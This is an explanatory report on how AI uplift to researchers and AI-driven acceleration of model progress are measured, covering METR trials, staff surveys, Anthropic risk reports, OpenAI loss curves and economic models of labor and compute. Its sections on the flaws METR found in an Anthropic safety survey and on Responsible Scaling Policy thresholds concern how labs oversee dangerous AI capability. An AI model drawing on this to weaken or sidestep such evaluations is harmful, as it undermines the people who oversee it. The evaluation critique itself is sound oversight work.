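### Faster tasks and more valuable work

AI can speed up some tasks far more than it raises a researcher's output, partly because people change what they work on when a task takes less time. METR (2026) therefore separates three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without AI. Uplift in value compares the value of their work with and without AI, and is the closest of the three to researcher uplift.

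Suppose an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code. AI makes the coding five times as fast but doesn't speed up the writing of documents. The same day's work now takes 4.8 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.67x. But the engineer still spends four hours coding and produces five times as much code. Without AI, this larger amount of work would take 24 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 3x.

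The uplift in value lies in between. In METR's example, value is the square root of the product of documents and code, so writing five times as much code makes the day's work √5, or about 2.24, times as valuable. The table gives the same calculation for other coding speeds.

| Speedup on coding | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
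| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 25x | 1.92x | 5x | 13x |

As coding gets faster, people's estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI increasingly overstate the value of that work. METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks, even though the project hardly needed one.

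The order of the three measures holds if people divide their time to produce the most value and know how much AI helps with each task, but the evidence on whether they know this is poor.

### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

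Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20 percent.

The slowdown is out of date, since those models could do much less on their own than current agents. The developers' estimates of their own speed were off by about 40 percentage points. They were judging work they had just finished, in code they knew well, and they thought the models had sped them up. That error is still relevant because most later estimates of uplift inside AI companies depend on the same kind of judgment.

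### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the original developers 18 percent less time, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. They took the new recruits 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have saved either group any time.

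METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

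Researchers can miss most of AI's benefit if a developer leaves a few tasks out of a trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on each of the other two. This cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26 percent. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10 percent.

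METR had cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Timekeeping got harder because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up its developers by early 2026, and that the trial's estimate is likely too low.

Researchers could stop developers from holding back individual tasks by assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but even more people would refuse to take part. Assigning fixed tasks would also prevent selection, but those tasks may not resemble the work people choose to do with AI.

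### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, and published the results in May 2026. The median estimate of how much AI raised the value of their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. The median estimate for speed was 3x.

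One of the value questions was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected higher answers to the second question, because several people have to coordinate, but the answers weren't clearly higher. Respondents may not have distinguished the questions as carefully as the survey's designers did.

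Respondents put the value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x estimate is close to the speedup that developers in the 2025 trial thought they were getting from AI while it was slowing them down. The respondents do different work from those developers and could still be right, but the similarity is a reason to discount all their estimates, including the later ones.

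The sample leaned toward people interested in the subject. Only about 2 percent of those contacted by email responded, and many of the other participants came from METR's professional networks. METR staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

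Anthropic got a higher figure from its own staff in March 2026, when it polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4x as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI models. The comparison was meant to cover the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

That wording should exclude most Cadillac tasks, but only if respondents applied it strictly. A researcher working on the same project as before, such as a study of a learning-rate schedule, may now make ten plots where two would have done. Anthropic itself expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4x, though it finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

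### A staff survey as safety evidence

A month before that poll, Anthropic had used a smaller survey to support a safety decision. Its February 2026 risk report assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating research, and relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Answering this requires the same kind of judgment as estimating uplift, although the question is about replacement.

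METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds several faults with the survey. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as under 50 percent, so answers of 1 percent and 45 percent looked the same. The introduction told staff that their answers would help rule the dangerous capability in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

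Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, which could have pressured them, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any sign of automated research. It also objected that a model could speed up AI research dramatically without being able to replace anyone, such as by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. Asking whether a model can replace a researcher would miss this, which is one reason to measure the speedup directly.

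### What a true fourfold uplift would imply

Redwood Research tests the 4x figure from Anthropic's poll by working out what it would imply. If Anthropic's staff really were working as if they were four times faster at everything, Redwood roughly estimates that overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration.

The post's author would also shorten the median forecast for an AI that can take over coding from four years to about 1.3, and the forecast for one that matches humans at AI research from five years to 2.5. Most of this change would come from learning that models were already more capable than they had seemed.

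The author thought this very unlikely and estimated, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview gave an uplift of about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. The estimates rest partly on an impression that well-informed Anthropic employees would say something closer to 1.5x. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A claim with such large consequences needs better support than a quick poll, and when Redwood wrote, Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it had asked the question.

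### Working back from output

Another approach starts with what people produce. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, and Kwa (2026) has worked out what this could mean for research as a whole. The simplest version treats research output as a combination of code and everything else:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β was 0.5 and AI helps only with coding, producing eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

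The estimate changes little if code and other work combine differently. If extra code is nearly useless without more thinking to go with it, researchers would spend less time coding and more time thinking. Coding must then have become even faster, about 23 times, to produce eight times the code, and the uplift is 2.75x. If code can replace a lot of other work, researchers would spend most of their time coding, so a speedup of just under five times would be enough, and the uplift is 2.91x.

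The estimate depends more on the assumption that each line is as useful as before. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x. AI also writes longer code. Developers in METR's 2025 trial added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Assuming a middle value of 1.83 lowers Kwa's range to 1.84x to 2.08x.

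However, even a 1.3x speedup on non-coding work would raise the simple estimate from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x but notes that others at METR disagree.

Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would take an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes estimated to take more than 24 hours in total. This method doesn't rely on contributors to judge their own productivity, but it measures the speedup on the tasks they chose with AI available, so it would fully count work they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI.

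### Programmers outside the AI companies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer called for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on AI use.

Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Not all of this was due to AI, so the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how output changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave average increases of 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level, though such methods can understate a gain that grows with practice.

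The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But people were also checking less of the work. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent.

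Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. This difference may help explain why AI slowed developers down in METR's 2025 trial, where they worked in mature projects.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much the added code accomplishes. Similarly, researchers who run more experiments don't necessarily learn more.

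### Which way the estimates are biased

The biases don't all point the same way, and they affect different kinds of evidence.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Evidence affected |
|---|---|---|
| People misjudge how long work would take without AI | Usually too high | Surveys |
| Cheap new tasks count at their old cost | Too high | Speed questions, Epoch AI's estimate |
| AI writes longer code | Too high | Code volume |
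| People use AI for coding because it is fun | Too high | Code volume |
| Developers withhold the tasks AI helps with most | Too low | METR's second trial |
| The estimate leaves out help with other work | Too low | Kwa's calculation |
| AI does research without speeding up any one person | Too low | Nearly all of it |

The upward biases in Anthropic's poll probably outweigh the downward ones. Its 4x is well above Redwood's estimate of 1.55x and Kwa's of 2.5x, neither of which assumes staff reports are accurate. For the spring of 2026, an uplift between those two estimates seems more likely than 4x, though that range is partly guesswork.

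Later staff reports are much higher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal reports from Anthropic employees that internal models now give them an uplift of about 12x. Cotra, who works at METR, also arrives at roughly 10x by working backward from the company's overall progress, and stresses that this would be extreme. It would be like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passed outside, which Anthropic probably couldn't have matched no matter how many people it hired.

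The employees may have used a less demanding measure, such as how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. In that case, the example of the engineer who divides the day between documents and code gives a rough conversion. An uplift of 12x on current tasks corresponds to about 4.8x in value, and the 4x from March to about 2.6x. The example is too simple to correct a survey with, but it suggests that a threefold rise in reported uplift could reflect less than a doubling in the value of the employees' work.

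## Whether the models themselves are improving faster

Faster researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find and testing them takes chips. Measuring the models is a more direct check. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released evidence about their rate of progress, but their findings conflict.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

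The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, and their combined time equaled that of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

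METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It considers this estimate very uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

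That interval applies to one way of analyzing the data. When METR analyzed the data in other ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', in which case 1.4 probably understates Anthropic's progress.

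The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (the best models already solve nearly everything in them), so the index depends on the few tests that are still hard. Most of these tasks have clear answers, and METR doesn't know how closely progress on them tracks progress on messier work.

### One good model or a faster trend

One unusually good model can look like an acceleration. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, and one model then scores 10 points above the trend. Over that year the index rises 25 points, or 1.67 times the usual amount, even if every later model improves at the old rate. We need several models from after the jump to tell whether the rate of improvement has changed.

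Claude Mythos Preview is an obvious candidate for a one-time jump in Anthropic's models, since it is the first in a family of larger models than Opus, the company's previous best. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) acknowledges that the scores of the public models alone could be explained by such a jump, with the rate of improvement otherwise unchanged. But METR also had scores for unreleased models, and these continue to rise too quickly for that explanation. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

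dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters for forecasts, because a company can't count on another jump but might keep a steeper slope. dprkay also suspects that some of the unreleased models may be versions of public ones, which would leave the graph with fewer independent points than it appears to have.

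### METR's estimate of AI's share

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. That is consistent with Anthropic's own measure of how much research AI leads, which rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. In October 2025, AI was already helping people write code, but it was leading very little research.

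METR also reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations,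 so even publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions affected evidence behind its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions, which is a reason to take its complaints about them seriously.

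*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Rapid progress may attract investors, but Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. It isn't clear which way these pressures would bias the data Anthropic gave METR.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

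A doubling matters to Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments. The policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarizes the July 2026 version as having two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
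- This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. It was less certain in the private version, which METR read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

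METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is a good point, because the difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. According to a commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic itself had become less confident in its "low" rating for automated research, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated.

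In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, though she didn't take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the unredacted version.

The disagreement depends partly on how to read the definition. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.72 times, which is less than double. But by Cotra's summary, total progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause, even if it doesn't account for the whole doubling. Expected progress also counts, so Anthropic could cross the threshold on a forecast.

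The ratio also depends on the comparison period. METR measured against the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The ratio should be lower if Anthropic had a faster stretch before then, and higher if AI was already speeding up research in 2025. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say with confidence whether the ratio is above or below 2.

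### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmark scores reflect both pretraining and reinforcement learning, while pretraining loss measures the effect of pretraining alone. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal pretraining losses on November 22 and argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress.

OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, the standard choice, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent. The table converts the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) in the same way.

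| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's measurements of 13 models' loss on the same code. OpenAI took the code from its own codebase and had held it out of training. The researchers fitted two straight lines with a break between them, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

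By this fit, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, compared with less than 0.09 from 2022 to early 2026. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) treats OpenAI's data as rare confirmation from a closed company that pretraining is still improving. The data are good evidence for that, whatever caused the break in the trend.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

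In a scaling law of the form L = A·C^−α + E, each tenfold increase in compute (C) cuts the reducible loss (L − E) by the same percentage, so each absolute reduction is smaller than the last.

Suppose a company's models start with a loss of 1.00, of which 0.50 is irreducible, and α is 0.05. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the reducible part shrinks by about 11 percent a year. Total loss falls from 1.00 to 0.946, then 0.897, then 0.854. The annual improvement drops from 0.054 to 0.049 to 0.043, although compute grows at the same rate.

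If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, loss falls by roughly α × ln(g) × (L − E) a year. Making that fall 7.1 times as large without changing α or E would require raising g to at least the power of 7.1. If effective compute had previously tripled each year, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold a year. That is very hard to believe, so the slow progress in the years before 2026 needs explaining as much as the faster progress in the months since.

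### What could have bent OpenAI's curve

There is a mundane explanation for those slow years. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread, OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human research and then used its accumulated chips for larger and larger runs, loss would fall suddenly without any help from AI.

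The timing fits, since Spud appeared close to the break in METR's graph, and gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take perhaps three or four months, so there was time for at least one more step up in scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss despite coming out about a year apart, which also supports the idea of a stall.

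gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. It makes a testable prediction. Once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and chips, loss should fall more slowly again. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the recent rate and more than three years at the old one.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the break may be an artifact. A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could produce such an artifact. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, so the total loss is 900. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 1,150 shorter tokens and the model predicts the file no better, the total is still 900 but the average falls to 0.78. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the total by the number of bytes in the file, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

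A small test set makes each score less precise, but it is less likely to produce a sudden break, because all 13 models were tested on the same code and an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. The kind of text is a bigger concern. If some of the test code came from OpenAI's own agents, a newer model trained on similar AI-written code would predict it more easily without being better at predicting text in general.

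AI may still have had an effect despite these objections. OpenAI's agents were running far more research tasks by the summer of 2026 than in January, and some of that work probably went into pretraining. But a training run that finished in February or March depended on research from months earlier, when agents did much less. AI is therefore a better explanation for a continued fast decline than for its start.

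### Why benchmark scores don't show the same break

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve next to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss falls over time at both companies, but the levels aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's test uses the company's private code. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

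Models can become much more capable with little change in loss. GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, also leaves loss unchanged.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of models' progress is not explained by lower loss. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. So about half the progress of these models came from something other than lower loss, though the share may be different at the leading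 companies with closed models.

OpenAI's data are puzzling in the opposite way. Loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026, but ECI didn't, and neither did MCI, an index METR uses in its own evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

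Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation METR proposed on December 5 for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. One model may keep making progress on a problem as it writes more, while another repeats itself. This ability affects index scores but not pretraining loss.

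For example, scores could have risen steadily in 2024 and 2025 because models learned to reason at length, then kept rising at the same rate in 2026 because pretraining improved. The index would show one straight line even though the cause had changed. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that was reviewed less than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls is weak evidence of how much faster a model's useful abilities are improving.

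### Google DeepMind's steady rate

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speedup in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and greater organizational investment.

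This is useful evidence because Google DeepMind also has strong models and plenty of reasons to use them in research. It also suggests that having models write most of the code isn't enough to speed up progress noticeably. But the company measured itself, and its index may not respond to the same improvements as AECI.

In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

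Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort each year to keep progressing at the same rate. AI could be supplying that extra effort, in which case progress would have slowed without it. A steady index shows that progress didn't accelerate, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. An executive describing new products also has less reason to be careful about cause and effect than someone writing a technical assessment.

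### Separating AI from chips, staff and new methods

Growth in staff or chips can explain an acceleration only if that growth also sped up. If a company doubled its staff every year both before and after October 2025, hiring would already be part of the old trend. Cotra assumes the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, and infers that AI must have sped up researchers by much more than it sped up the models' improvement. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration.

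Experiment compute is harder to rule out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will also give them more chips. The argument uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labor, and the company responds by doubling experiment compute. The extra labor multiplies progress by 1.46 and the extra compute by 1.37, so together they double it. Labor accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, applies this split to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, which gives AI 44 percent of the total and experiment compute 36 percent.

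Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic expanded its experiment compute in this way, and that each additional chip costs the same. If the cost instead rose steeply, because the company had to take chips from training or customers, Anthropic would add fewer chips and more of the credit would go to AI. AI's share would return to 80 percent if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. One Anthropic staff member did mention compute, though, telling METR that researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

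AI's contribution could also include the extra chips, as well as the extra ideas, if Anthropic bought those chips for experiments because its agents could make use of them. Tadepalli's division is still more useful for predicting future progress, because a company with equally good agents but no spare chips would get only part of the gain.

A new training method could also have caused the acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies began using more reinforcement learning to train models that reason before answering. Commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist attributes that acceleration mainly to OpenAI and notes that Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore appears to have sped up once, by a factor of about two, and Anthropic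 may have benefited from reasoning models later.

This objection is strong because the two changes look alike, and AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. It also fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. But METR's estimate is about what sustains the faster rate now, and METR's reasons for attributing most of that to AI are redacted.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic adopted a better training method in late 2025 and AI added little, its rate of progress should settle at the new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is the main cause, the rate should keep increasing as AI takes over more of the research, unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly. Other companies with similar agents should also speed up, after a delay while their improvements reach finished models.

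Companies could test this sooner with their own records. Randomly taking AI away from some research teams would be the cleanest method, but METR's trials with developers showed that few people would agree to it. A more practical test would compare how many compute multipliers researchers found per unit of experiment compute before and after they began using agents. If that number rose, additional chips alone couldn't explain the improvement. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which might allow such a comparison, but Anthropic redacted them.

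## From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic employees have reported an uplift of about 12x, while METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because coding is only part of a researcher's work and researchers need chips to test their ideas. Progress also comes from training with more compute every year, not only from the methods researchers find.

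### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which explained the bottleneck in code review, has a simple formula:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose a researcher spends 40 percent of their time coding, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 64, with 60 hours of other work and 4 hours of coding, so the researcher is 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 hours would remain, so the speedup can never exceed 1.67.

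Making the coding faster still would save at most four more hours. Speeding up the other work by just a quarter would save twelve.

Amdahl's law covers only the speedup on tasks the researcher was already doing. Suppose AI makes coding 10 times faster and the researcher still spends 40 percent of their time on it, so they produce 10 times as much code. If research output is code^0.4 × other work^0.6, output rises by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, which is above the law's limit of 1.67.

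The share of work that AI can speed up also changes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, separates two effects of better AI, which does more research per unit of compute and takes over tasks that only humans could do before. By Amdahl's law, doing 40 percent of the work 10 times as fast gives an overall speedup of 1.56. Doing that same 40 percent 100 times as fast raises the overall speedup only to 1.66, while doing 80 percent of the work 10 times as fast raises it to 3.6.

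### Labor and compute as joint inputs

A researcher with a new learning-rate schedule also needs chips to find out whether it works. The simplest way to combine the two inputs is a Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = labor^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters. Doubling both inputs always doubles output. If a is 0.5, doubling labor alone multiplies output by 1.41, and ten times the labor multiplies it by 3.2.

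The researcher in the first example coded ten times as fast and worked 1.56 times as fast overall. If everyone at the company gained as much, equal weights would give 1.56^0.5, or 1.25 times the research output. Redwood Research assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one third from more training compute. On that split, overall progress would be 2/3 × 1.25 + 1/3, or 1.17 times as fast.

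With a Cobb-Douglas function, enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. Economists use a more general form when they don't want to assume this:

research output = (a × labor^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The new quantity, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher. At σ = 0, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and increasing only one of them can't raise output beyond a certain limit.

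The table shows what happens to research output if labor grows and experiment compute doesn't, starting from equal weights.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10x labor | 100x labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | No limit |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the value in the table's second row and gets a limit of about 30x, which would still fit a year of progress into less than two weeks. The table also shows why today's data can't show which elasticity is right. At ten times the labor, elasticities of 0.83 and 2 give results that differ by a factor of only about 1.5, well within the error of any current measurement. At a hundred times the labor, they differ by a factor of five.

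### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips. They used 27 data points from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute could easily replace labor. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

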